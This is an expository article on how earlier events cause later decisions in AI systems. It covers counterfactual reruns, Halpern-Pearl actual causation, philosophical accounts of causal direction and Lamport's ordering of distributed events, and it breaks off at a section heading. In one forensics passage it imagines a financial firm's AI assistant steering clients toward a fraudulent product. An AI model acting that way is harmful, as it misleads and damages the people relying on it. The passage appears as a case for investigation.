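# Time and causality in explanations of AI systems: which earlier events produced a later decision

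## What does it mean to say that an earlier event caused a later decision?

A causal explanation of a decision names an event that made a difference to it. When an AI system runs over time, as a car's controller or a language model working through a long task does, that event often happened well before the decision. It might be a sensor reading, a message, an action or a step of reasoning. Work on such explanations draws on philosophy, where David Hume in the eighteenth century tied causes to what would have happened without them. It also draws on the mathematics of causal models, much of it due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people.

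Explainable AI has mostly dealt with systems that take one input and give one output. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) point out in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* that SHAP and LIME, the two most popular methods for explaining predictions about business processes, come from work on images and tables and ignore the time structure of event logs. This matters because changing one event in a sequence may change the events after it, whereas blacking out one pixel of a photograph leaves the other pixels as they were.

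### The alarm monitor

A small invented system is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A monitor takes one reading x(t) each minute and keeps a running number, its state s(t), by the rule

s(t) = 0.5 s(t−1) + x(t), starting from s(0) = 0.

Each minute, the system halves its old state and adds the new reading. It sounds an alarm in any minute when the state is at least 1.5. (Published models have a similar form. For example, *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) combines 0.6 of the previous step's influence with 0.4 of a newly drawn value.) If the readings over four minutes are 0, 1, 1, 0, the states are 0, 1, 1.5, 0.75, and the alarm sounds at minute 3. The trace of the run is the step-by-step record of these inputs, states and outputs.

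The alarm sounded at minute 3 but not at minute 2, although the reading was just as high at both. The difference was the state the monitor carried in, which was 0 going into minute 2 and 1 going into minute 3. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed the social sciences and found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A snapshot explanation, based only on minute 3, can cite the high reading but can't explain why the alarm sounded then rather than at minute 2.

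The snapshot and the carried-over state are together enough to compute the alarm, but they don't show how the state arose. If readings can take fractional values, a reading of 1 followed by one of 0.5 would also have left the state at 1. The state contains everything about the past that affects the monitor's future behaviour, but it doesn't record the events themselves, so an explanation that names an event has to use the trace.

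### Changing the past

A precise definition of "made a difference" requires a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that determine how some variables depend on others. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) distinguish exogenous variables, whose values are set outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values are set by the equations. In their definition, only endogenous variables can be causes, so the monitor's readings need equations too. These can be as simple as x(t) = u(t), where u(t) is the quantity the sensor measures. The equations for the state and the alarm complete the model.

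The equals sign here works like an assignment in a computer program, in that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its equation. In the model, the analyst replaces that variable's equation with a constant, leaves the other equations unchanged, and computes the later values from them. If the analyst sets s(2) to 0, s(3) falls to 1 and the alarm stays off. The reading x(2) remains 1 because no equation makes the reading depend on the state.

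A counterfactual run is the run that would have followed if a stated part of the past had been different. To compute one for the monitor, the analyst keeps the outside conditions as they were, makes the intervention, and solves the equations minute by minute.

| Run | Readings, minutes 1–4 | State, minutes 1–4 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 0.75 | Minute 3 |
| Minute-2 reading removed | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0.5 | None |
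| Minute-3 reading removed | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | None |
| High reading moved from minute 2 to minute 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 1.25, 0.625 | None |
| Both high readings one minute later | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1.5 | Minute 4 |

An event is a but-for cause of an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it, with the rest of the past unchanged except for what removing the event would itself change. This is a standard test in law, and Halpern and Pearl quote Hume's statement of it: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." Both high readings pass the test, because removing either one would prevent the alarm. The zero at minute 4 fails, because the state at minute 3 does not depend on it.

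The but-for test is enough for this trace, but it fails under preemption, where a backup would have produced the same effect anyway. Richer definitions of causation exist for such cases. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) notes that a widely used definition by Halpern reduces to the but-for test when the analyst holds nothing else fixed.

The row with the moved reading shows a run with the same two high readings as the actual one, in the same order, but no alarm. A reading of 1 adds 0.5 to the state one minute later but only 0.25 two minutes later, so s(3) reaches only 1.25, which is below the alarm threshold. "Two high readings caused the alarm" is therefore incomplete, and so is "one high reading and then another". The explanation has to include that the readings came at minutes 2 and 3, or at least that they came one minute apart.

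Miller cites a type of causal chain in which the order of events is irrelevant. For example, two people win if both their coins land heads, whoever flips first. Where the delay between events matters, listing them in order is not enough. *Put the World Back* (2026), a paper on reasoning about time series, points out that order alone does not distinguish a lag of one hour from a lag of one week.

An explanation needs to specify the effect as carefully as the cause. If both high readings come one minute later, the alarm sounds at minute 4, so the shift prevents the alarm at minute 3 but does not prevent an alarm altogether. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a simulated self-driving car on a track with obstacles. Removing one obstacle from a run that had ended in a crash changed how the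 car crashed but did not prevent a crash. If the effect is "a crash", the obstacle seems to have made no difference. The paper therefore looks for the obstacles that account for the particular type of crash, such as a collision with a given obstacle, and lets the user decide which crashes count as the same.

They also found that an explanation that ignores time can attribute a car's crash to obstacles further down the track that the car never got near. The car's controller repeatedly observes, steers and moves, so an obstacle can affect the path only through something the car observed before the crash.

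Since both high readings are but-for causes of the alarm, an analyst may want to know how much each contributed. A common way to measure this is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, which gives each input at each time step an attribution score. The analyst adds the candidate causes one at a time, in every possible order, and a cause's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when it is added. In the monitor, whichever high reading is added last switches the alarm on, so each gets 0.5. The scores depend on which outcome the analyst chooses. If the outcome is instead the size of the state at minute 3, the minute-2 reading gets 0.5 and the minute-3 reading gets 1. The order in which the analyst adds the causes need not be the order in which they happened.

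### Actual causes and general causes

An actual cause brought about an effect in one particular run, as in "the readings at minutes 2 and 3 caused this alarm." A general cause tends to bring about effects of a certain kind, as in "high readings close together cause alarms." Philosophers also call the first token causation and the second type causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists "singular" as another name for token causation. Kleinberg's *An Introduction to Time and Causality* contrasts the question of what gave someone food poisoning with the question of what causes heart disease.

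A general causal claim and a claim about what caused a particular event cannot replace each other. High readings tend to set off the monitor's alarm, but the run 1, 0, 1, 0 has two high readings and no alarm. Someone investigating a failure needs the actual cause. Elimelech and colleagues set aside statistical models built for prediction for this reason, since the failure may be rare and the question is about the past. Finding the actual cause still involves general knowledge, because the equations are general. Halpern and Pearl use them as background knowledge about which kinds of event can cause which others, and then ask what caused a particular event, such as the forest fire of June 10, 2000.

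Their verdicts are always relative to a model, and they regard this as a strength. In the model above, the alarm threshold cannot be a cause of the alarm because it is a fixed part of an equation. If it were a variable, it would pass the but-for test as well as either reading does, since the monitor would have stayed silent had the threshold been 1.6. An engineer deciding whether to recalibrate the monitor would want to include it as a variable; someone looking for the event that set off the alarm would probably leave it out. The definition of actual causation is also disputed. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) observes that the existing frameworks define general causation precisely, whereas no single mathematical definition of actual causation is generally accepted, and some philosophers think there should be several.

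### Three levels of access

The discussion so far has assumed that the equations are known. For most AI systems they are not, at least in a form anyone can read, so what an investigator can establish depends on the level of access: logs only, the ability to rerun the system with a changed past, or open internals. These levels loosely follow the hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). The paper's central theorem is that data from a lower layer almost always leave questions at higher layers open.

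Good logs alone can establish what happened and when. They rule out as causes any events that came after the decision or never reached the system. With many traces, they also show which events tend to occur together, or which series helps to forecast another (Granger causality, covered in a later section). Inferring causes from these patterns requires assumptions about how the system works.

An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how badly inferring causation from correlation can go wrong. In an invented population, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The drug looked effective because doctors had mostly prescribed it to patients with a symptom found only in people with a natural resistance to the disease.

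The monitor has the same problem. Suppose another device sounds its alarm at the second high reading, however long ago the first one came. On the readings 0, 1, 1, 0, both devices sound the alarm at minute 3. If high readings always come as one adjacent pair per run, no amount of logged readings and alarms will distinguish the devices. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that more data of the same kind do not help if they never include the situations in which the candidate models differ. The researchers also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the digit's size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of that kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based labels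 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels would differ from them.

**Rerunning with a changed past.** An investigator can restore the system to a recorded moment, change something and let it continue. The rerun shows only the effects of the change the investigator tried. Moving the high reading from minute 2 to minute 1 distinguishes the two devices, because the counting device still sounds its alarm and the monitor does not. Removing either reading would not distinguish them, because both devices would stay silent.

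Medical researchers can rarely rerun a single case with one thing changed. Bareinboim and colleagues ask whether patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it, and no experiment can treat those patients again. With software, an investigator can often restart the system from the same point. If the system is deterministic and the investigator has its full input, the rerun with one change is the counterfactual run.

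Randomness complicates this because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so two continuations from the same point may differ even if nobody changed anything. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) distinguishes three guarantees that "replay" may refer to: that the rerun restores the state, that it repeats exactly when the system's choices and the random draws are the same, and that it gives the same distribution of outcomes when the draws are new. Researchers can reuse the same draws to ask what would have happened in that particular run, or use new draws to ask how often an outcome would follow from that point.

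*ReplayRCA* (2026) measures how replacing one action changes the success rate of an AI agent that acts through software tools. It restores the environment to its state just before a step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue, repeating this five times. It then does the same with the original action and compares the success rates. Without this comparison, any replacement would seem to fix the failure if the agent often succeeds on a second attempt. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that such a rerun does not establish a cause by itself. The experimenter must also state the controls, the number of repeats and whatever else might have differed.

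**Open internals.** With the monitor's equations in hand, nobody needs to run it. Substituting backwards gives

s(3) = 0.25 x(1) + 0.5 x(2) + x(3),

and this answers every question about the state at minute 3, including questions about readings that no one has tried. A short note by Pearl's group at UCLA, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, makes the general claim that computing a counterfactual takes a model of this kind, or at least knowledge of some of its properties.

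Access to a neural network's weights is less informative than it sounds. People can read a model with three coefficients directly, but a network with billions of weights can remain opaque even to the company that trained it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise investigators to treat the results of techniques such as comparing weights or probing a network's internal activity as indicators rather than automatic proof of a cause.

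Real investigators seldom work at only one level. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm holds the logs and can replay the parts it controls, but the model belongs to another company. A replay may depend on the model version, the random seed and the documents the assistant could retrieve at the time. If the provider has since updated the model, the firm can still run the assistant, but it can no longer assume that it is testing the system that misled its clients.

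## Must a cause come before its effect, and is coming before enough?

An investigator who has only logs can at least discard every event that came after the decision. This assumes that causes come before their effects. People routinely make the same assumption. Kleinberg notes that someone with food poisoning thinks back over what they ate before they fell ill, and ignores meals from a month ago. Philosophers disagree about whether coming first is part of what it means to be a cause or only a reliable sign of one.

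### Time as part of the definition

Hume defined a cause as "an object, followed by another", where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. Readers have always taken "followed by" to mean followed in time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001). On that reading, an effect cannot precede its cause, because the cause is by definition the earlier of two regularly paired events.

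Few causes are always followed by their effects. Many smokers never get lung cancer, for example. Later philosophers therefore replaced "always followed by" with "makes more likely". In *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, Suppes (1984) calls an event B a prima facie cause of A if B occurs earlier than A and A is more probable given B than it is overall. One of his examples is a study of cholera inoculation in 818 people. Of the 279 inoculated people, 276 (99%) escaped the disease, compared with 749 (92%) of the whole group. Inoculation came first, and inoculated people were more likely to escape cholera than the group overall, so inoculation is a prima facie cause of escaping it.

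Without the time condition, the definition would work just as well backwards. Of the 749 people who escaped cholera, 37% had been inoculated, compared with 34% of the whole group, so escaping cholera also raises the probability of an earlier inoculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains that whenever A raises the probability of B, B also raises the probability of A. Both claims mean that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), which stays the same when A and B swap places, so only the dates distinguish the cause from the effect.

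The main objection to defining the cause as the earlier of two causally related events is that this settles the direction of causation by stipulation. The definition doesn't explain why causes come first, and it rules out backward causation, which some physicists take seriously.

### The barometer and the storm

An event can come before another and raise its probability without causing it. A barometer falls before a storm, for example, but doesn't cause the storm. Suppose, with invented figures, that air pressure is low on one day in five. On those days the barometer falls 90% of the time and a storm follows 80% of the time. On other days the figures are 10% and 5%. Suppose also that, among days with the same pressure, whether the barometer falls is independent of whether a storm follows. A storm then follows on 57% of the days when the barometer falls and on only 7% of the days when it doesn't.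 But once the pressure is known, the barometer doesn't change the probability of a storm, which on a low-pressure day is 80% whether or not the barometer falls.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this screening off, meaning that the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. Suppes calls a prima facie cause spurious if some earlier set of alternatives, such as the pressure being low or not low, screens it off from its effect in the same way. The alternatives have to be earlier than the cause. If later events counted, and smoking caused cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, the tar would screen off the smoking and the definition would make smoking a spurious cause.

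Suppes's definition can exclude real causes in two ways. First, Suppes concedes that someone who has already seen the data can always construct an artificial earlier event that makes any prima facie cause spurious. He therefore suggests judging causes relative to a fixed set of concepts. Second, a real cause may not raise the overall probability of its effect. If most smokers live in the country, and city pollution is a stronger cause of cancer than smoking, smokers as a group may get less cancer than non-smokers. Some philosophers responded by comparing only cases with the same other causes, but that requires knowing what the other causes are, so the definition no longer relies only on probabilities and dates.

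People and language models both commit the post hoc fallacy, which is treating one event as the cause of another merely because it came first. Kleinberg gives the example of someone who catches flu shortly after a flu shot and blames the shot, although the vaccine contains only an inactive form of the virus.

### Explaining the direction

Reichenbach tried to reverse the usual order of explanation by deriving the direction of time from causation. He started from the pattern in the barometer example, which he called a conjunctive fork. In such a fork, two events are correlated, a third makes each more likely, and the correlation disappears among cases that are alike with respect to the third. If an earlier event plays this third role and no later event does, the fork is open to the future. Our world has many forks open to the future and few or none open to the past. Reichenbach proposed that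 the direction from cause to effect is the direction in which most such forks are open.

Screening off alone isn't enough to identify a common cause, because a middle link in a chain also screens off the first event from the last. Some correlations also have no causal source. Kleinberg points out that smartphone use and the number of Starbucks stores are correlated just because both have grown steadily.

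In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis looked for the direction of causation in counterfactuals instead. He observed that we can often say how tomorrow would differ if today were different, but hardly ever how yesterday would. He considered a simple recipe for such judgements, which is to keep the actual past until shortly before the change, make the change with as little disturbance as possible, and let events follow the laws of nature from there. A counterfactual run of the alarm monitor follows essentially this recipe. Lewis thought the recipe worked well in ordinary cases, but he rejected it as a definition because it imposes the asymmetry "by fiat" and rules out exceptions such as time travel.

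He also set aside what he called back-tracking arguments. "If the alarm had stayed silent, one of the readings would have to have been lower" is a reasonable inference about the monitor's past, but it doesn't mean that the alarm caused the reading.

Lewis's own theory ranks possible worlds by their similarity to ours, using standards that don't mention the direction of time. The most important standard is avoiding large, varied violations of natural law, and the next is maximizing the region that matches our world exactly. His example is a world in which President Nixon presses the nuclear button. A tiny "miracle", a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, would be enough to make him press it without changing anything earlier. Making everything afterwards match the actual world would take an enormous miracle. It would have to stop the missiles and remove Nixon's fingerprint on the button,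 his memory of pressing it, the click recorded on tape and the light that had already left through the window. The closest world therefore shares our past but has a different future.

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga found a serious flaw in this explanation. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we run the laws backwards from 8:05, the egg returns to its shell only if vibrations in the air and the pan converge on it with extreme precision. Moving a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 prevents this. So one small miracle after the event is enough to produce a history in which Gretta never cracked the egg, yet everything after 8:05 matches our world exactly, including the misleading traces of her having cracked it. Elga argues that the same is true of many ordinary processes, such as milk mixing into coffee.

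Elga's argument undermines Lewis's explanation of the asymmetry, but not the asymmetry itself, which still has no settled explanation. Fernandes (2023) points out in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation* that the laws of physics are mostly the same in both directions of time. Fernandes reviews accounts based on statistical mechanics, agency and forks, and concludes that none is yet complete. An analyst of software does not need a complete account, because the recipe Lewis rejected fails only in circumstances that no ordinary computer is in.

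### Causes that seem to come at the same time or later

The alarm monitor shows a problem with a strict rule that causes come first. The alarm at minute 3 depended on the reading at minute 3, but on a clock that counts whole minutes neither came before the other, so Suppes's condition would exclude the reading as a cause. A finer clock solves the problem, since the program has to take the reading before it can update the state and check the threshold. Kleinberg describes the same difficulty in economics. If inflation and national output affect each other within months, yearly figures cannot show which changed first.

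Some causes may be simultaneous with their effects. In an example of Kant's, a ball resting on a cushion makes a hollow that lasts as long as the ball lies there. Intervening shows which is the cause better than timing does. Putting a ball on the cushion produces a hollow, but pressing a hollow into the cushion doesn't produce a ball.

Backward causation, in which an effect comes before its cause, is a more radical idea. The best-known argument against it is the "bilking" argument, which the philosopher Max Black published in 1956. Suppose the magician Houdini regularly predicts coin tosses correctly, and someone suggests that each toss causes the earlier prediction. Once Houdini has made a prediction, anyone can prevent the toss or arrange the opposite result. The prediction has already happened by then, so the toss can't have caused it.

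Defenders of backward causation reply that preventing a toss shows only that there was no backward cause on that occasion, and that undisturbed tosses might still cause earlier predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject concludes that Black's argument may be weaker than he thought. The argument is a good practical test, though it is open to dispute as a proof that backward causation is impossible.

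Consider a controller that charges a large battery at 2 pm on days when demand for electricity will peak at 6 pm. The charging seems to respond to something that hasn't happened yet. To apply Black's test, the grid operator waits until the battery has charged and then pays factories to shut down, so that no peak occurs. On another day, the operator leaves demand alone but replaces the controller's noon demand forecast with a low one. The controller doesn't charge the battery, but the peak still arrives. The charging therefore depends on the forecast and not on the peak itself. Charging and peaks usually occur together because hot weather produces both the high forecast and the high demand, just as low pressure produces both the falling barometer and the storm. Defenders of backward causation can appeal to Houdini's success because nothing else seems to explain it, but here the weather and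 the forecast fully explain why the battery charges before a peak.

Demand peaks on earlier evenings may well be among the causes of the battery's afternoon charging, since the forecasting model probably learned from them. "The battery charges in the afternoon because demand rises in the evening" is therefore acceptable as a general explanation, but it is wrong if it means that this evening's peak caused this afternoon's charging.

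Some methods for learning rules from data use the direction of time to sort relationships. Karimi and Hamilton (2010), in *Generation and Interpretation of Temporal Decision Rules*, describe a method called TIMERS, which joins several consecutive records into a window and learns if-then rules for the value of one variable. It compares how accurate the rules are when they use different parts of the window:

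- A set of rules is instantaneous if it uses only values from the same time step as the one it predicts.
- It is possibly causal if it uses only earlier values.
- It is acausal if it uses at least one later value and none from the same time step.

Karimi and Hamilton assume that backward causation doesn't occur, so they treat an acausal result as a sign of a hidden common cause. If the battery's log contained the charging and the demand but no forecasts, the evening peak might well be the best predictor of whether the battery had charged, and the method would correctly warn of a hidden common cause. The word "possibly" is necessary because a rule that predicts storms from earlier barometer readings would pass the test, even though the readings don't cause storms. Granger causality has the same weakness.

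### When the log has the wrong order

These methods take the order of the records as given. But a record's timestamp may differ from the time the event happened. Kleinberg gives a medical example. Continuous glucose monitors measure the fluid between cells, where changes show up about 5 to 15 minutes later than in the blood. A patient may eat, inject insulin, and only then see a rise in glucose that began before the injection. In the log, insulin appears to raise glucose, though it actually lowers it. Shifting the readings by a fixed amount doesn't fully correct this, because the distortion also depends on the glucose level and how it is changing.

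Batching can also reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose one component sends its records to a central log every ten seconds, and the log stamps them on arrival. A warning from second 1 is then stamped second 10. If another component reacts to the warning at second 3 and logs its decision immediately, the decision appears to come before the warning.

Separate clocks cause a similar problem. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), Lamport put the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at about one part in a million, or nearly a tenth of a second a day. Two computers can exchange many messages in that time, so their combined logs may show a reply before the question.

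Lamport's solution was to define the order of events without using clocks. He treats a system as a set of processes, each with its own sequence of events, that send one another messages. One event happened before another if any of these conditions holds:

1. Both are in the same process, and the first comes earlier in its sequence.
2. The first is the sending of a message, and the second is the receipt of that message.
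3. The first happened before some third event, which happened before the second.

His example involves a scheduler and two other processes, here called P1 and P2. P1 sends the scheduler a request and then sends P2 a message. After receiving the message, P2 sends the scheduler its own request, which arrives before P1's. The table adds another event, c, and numbers that a later paragraph explains.

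| Event | Process | What happens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | P1 | Sends a request to the scheduler | 1 |
| b | P1 | Sends a message to P2 | 2 |
| c | P1 | Saves a note to its own memory | 3 |
| d | P2 | Receives P1's message | 3 |
| e | P2 | Sends a request to the scheduler | 4 |
| f | Scheduler | Receives P2's request | 5 |
| g | Scheduler | Receives P1's request | 6 |

The definition gives the right order, with a before e, although someone who read only the scheduler's log would think that P2 had asked first. Event a happened before b in P1, b happened before d because a message connects them, and d happened before e in P2. By the third condition, a therefore happened before e.

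The relation is only a partial order, meaning it leaves some pairs of events unordered. No chain of steps and messages connects c with e in either direction, so Lamport calls them concurrent. A perfect clock would probably show that one came first, but neither P1's note nor P2's request could have affected the other.

The numbers come from Lamport's logical clocks. Each process counts its own events and attaches its current count to every message, and the receiver moves its own count past that number. An event that happened before another always gets the lower number, but the reverse isn't always true. Event c has a lower number than e, although the two are concurrent. To put all events in a single list, Lamport sorts them by number and breaks ties by an arbitrary ranking of the processes, so a log sorted this way lists even concurrent events one after another.

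Even when one event happened before another, the relation shows only that the first could have influenced the second. P1's message might have been about something else, and P2 might have sent its request anyway. Rerunning the system without the message would show whether the request depended on it.

The relation can also miss influence if the log omits a channel. Lamport imagines someone who makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The system may put the friend's request first, because it has no record of the call. The same gap can arise when two AI agents share a folder. If one writes a file and the other reads it, the log must record the write as sending a message and the read as receiving it. Otherwise the agents' actions may look concurrent even when one agent was following the other's instructions.

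## How is time written into a causal model?

The but-for test can miss a cause even when every event is in the right order. In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Her throw is clearly the cause, but it fails the but-for test, because without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this late preemption, because the backup cause is still on its way when the effect happens.

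A causal model without time cannot separate the two throws at all. Let ST, BT and BS stand for "Suzy throws", "Billy throws" and "the bottle shatters", each 1 if true and 0 if false, with the equation

BS = ST or BT.

Swapping Suzy and Billy doesn't change this equation, so no definition of causation that uses only the model can pick out Suzy's throw as the cause. Halpern and Pearl point out that the equation fits equally well if both rocks hit at the same moment, when it would be reasonable to call both throws causes.

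### Halpern's three conditions

Picking out Suzy takes a more detailed model and a more permissive test than but-for. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives such a test. In a given model with given outside conditions, one or more events are an actual cause of an effect if they meet three conditions:

1. The events and the effect all occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if the analyst holds these at their actual values and changes the events, the effect does not occur.
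3. No smaller selection of the events meets the first two conditions.

The variables held at their actual values are the contingency. In symbols, condition 2 is

[X ← x′, W ← w] not-E.

The square brackets contain the interventions, and the statement after the brackets is true once the analyst has made those interventions. X stands for the supposed cause, x′ for some other value of X, W for the contingency, w for the actual values of W, and E for the effect. Condition 3 rules out causes that include unnecessary events. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" does not count as a further cause.

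In the model without time, neither throw is an actual cause by itself, because the bottle still shatters if only one of Suzy and Billy throws. It stays intact only if neither of them throws, so the actual cause is the pair of throws, and Halpern calls each throw part of a cause.

Earlier versions of the definition also allowed contingencies that never happened, such as Billy not throwing. This makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw, but also on Billy's, so those versions needed an extra clause to rule out Billy's throw as a cause. Suppose instead that A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The first version also let an analyst imagine that B had fired and C had not, and so conclude that A's loading the gun caused the death. Holding variables only at their actual values blocks this argument, because B did not fire.

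### Two models of the broken bottle

Halpern and Pearl offer two ways to make the model detailed enough. One adds the variables SH, "Suzy's rock hits", and BH, "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle", with the equations

SH = ST,
BH = BT and not SH,
BS = SH or BH.

In the actual run, Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle, so BH is 0. Without Suzy's throw, BH would be 1 and the bottle would still shatter. But if the analyst removes Suzy's throw while holding BH at 0, nothing hits the bottle and it survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not Billy throws, no matter which other variables are held at their actual values.

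This model assumes the order of the hits. The equation for BH lets Suzy's hit prevent Billy's, and no equation does the reverse. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge the objection that this programs the answer into the model, especially since what really stops Billy's rock from hitting is the broken bottle. Their other model meets the objection with a copy of each variable for each time step:

hit(t) = throw(t) and not broken(t−1),
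broken(t) = broken(t−1) or hit(t).

Suzy throws at step 1, Billy throws at step 2, and nobody throws at step 3.

| Run | Throw, steps 1–3 | Hit, steps 1–3 | Broken, steps 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, hit(2) held at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

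The verdicts are the same as before, but the equations no longer mention Suzy or Billy. The same rule applies at every step, and the order comes from the record of who threw when. The model assumes that the throws fall in different steps and that each rock lands in the step in which it was thrown. If one step were long enough to include both throws, the cause would again be the pair of throws, as in the model without time.

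Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, draw a general rule from the example. To support the claim that one event rather than another was the cause, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. The variable can record timing or any other evidence that distinguishes the two, such as, in a court case, the side on which a bullet entered the body. Suppose two AI agents each send a command to shut down a server. If the log records only the two commands and the shutdown, it doesn't show which command caused the shutdown. The time at which the server received each command, or an error message in reply to one of them, might show which one did.

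Halpern and Hitchcock regard the choice of variables as partly subjective but open to criticism. They suggest distrusting a verdict that keeps reversing as the modeller adds detail. They also suspect, without a general proof, that extra variables matter only if they create a new causal path, as the hits variables do by connecting Suzy's throw to Billy's failure to hit.

Holding a later event fixed can also produce verdicts that most people would reject. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and will make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If the poison is held fixed, removing the antidote would kill the victim, so the antidote counts as an actual cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. The same method, holding fixed an event that depended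 on the supposed cause, correctly identifies Suzy. To separate the two cases, Halpern has to add judgements about which contingencies are normal.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the debate has focused on how to ignore a backup and seldom on why anyone should. Beckers's own definition lets the analyst simplify the model by deleting arrows. For the bottle, the analyst deletes the arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering, so the equation leaves the outcome open whenever Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle might then have survived without Suzy's throw, which is enough to make the throw a cause. Beckers justifies the deletion by arguing that someone who isn't certain of the full model should still take its simpler versions seriously. The two definitions agree about the bottle, and Halpern admits to knowing no convincing way to show that any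 definition is right.

### Hastening and delaying

When a model includes time, "the effect" can mean an event at a particular moment or an event at any moment up to some limit. The alarm monitor shows the difference. Each minute it halves its state, adds the new reading, and sounds an alarm if the result is 1.5 or above. Suppose the readings are 0, 1, 1, 1.

| Run | Readings, minutes 1–4 | State, minutes 1–4 | Alarm |
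|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | Minutes 3 and 4 |
| Minute-2 reading removed | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1.5 | Minute 4 |
| Minute-3 reading removed | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0.5, 1.25 | None |
| Minute-4 reading removed | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 0.75 | Minute 3 |

Without the minute-2 reading, the alarm would still sound, but at minute 4 instead of minute 3. The reading is therefore a but-for cause of "the alarm sounds at minute 3" but not of "the alarm sounds by minute 4". The minute-3 reading is a but-for cause of both.

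Philosophers have argued over the opposite case, in which an event delays an effect. In an example by Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain, the June fire would not have happened, since the forest would already have burned. Bennett rejected the conclusion that the rain caused a forest fire, and insisted that no theory should persuade anyone that delaying a fire, even by a minute, is causing one.

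Halpern and Pearl avoid the conclusion by giving the fire variable three values: no fire, fire in May and fire in June. The April rain is then a cause of the June fire but not of there being a fire. A low reading can delay the monitor's alarm in the same way. In the run 0, 0, 1, 1, the zero at minute 2 is a cause of the alarm first sounding at minute 4 rather than minute 3, but not of it sounding by minute 4.

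The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that the basic test of causation is whether an event hastens or delays the effect. Halpern and Pearl reply that Suzy's throw would fail this test if the effect is that the bottle is broken at step 3, because the bottle would have been broken then without her throw. As a clearer example, they add that Joe can't drink a cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night. Suzy caused that too, although Joe would have missed the drink at the same time if Billy alone had thrown. An event can therefore cause an effect without changing its timing, and Bennett's forest suggests that changing the timing isn't enough to make an event a cause.

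Whether the minute-2 reading helped to cause an alarm by minute 4 depends on what the monitor does after its first alarm. Suppose it sends the operator only one message, in the first minute that the state reaches 1.5. A message at minute 4 would then be a backup, like Billy's rock, sent only if the monitor had sent none before. If the analyst holds "no message at minute 4" fixed and removes the minute-2 reading, the operator gets no message at all. By Halpern's conditions, the minute-2 reading is an actual cause of the operator being alerted by minute 4, and the minute-4 reading, which arrived after the message, is not. If the monitor instead sounds a new alarm every minute, the alarm at minute 4 did happen, so the analyst cannot hold its absence fixed. The minute-2 reading is then only part of a cause, together with the minute-4 reading.

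### Unrolled and summary graphs

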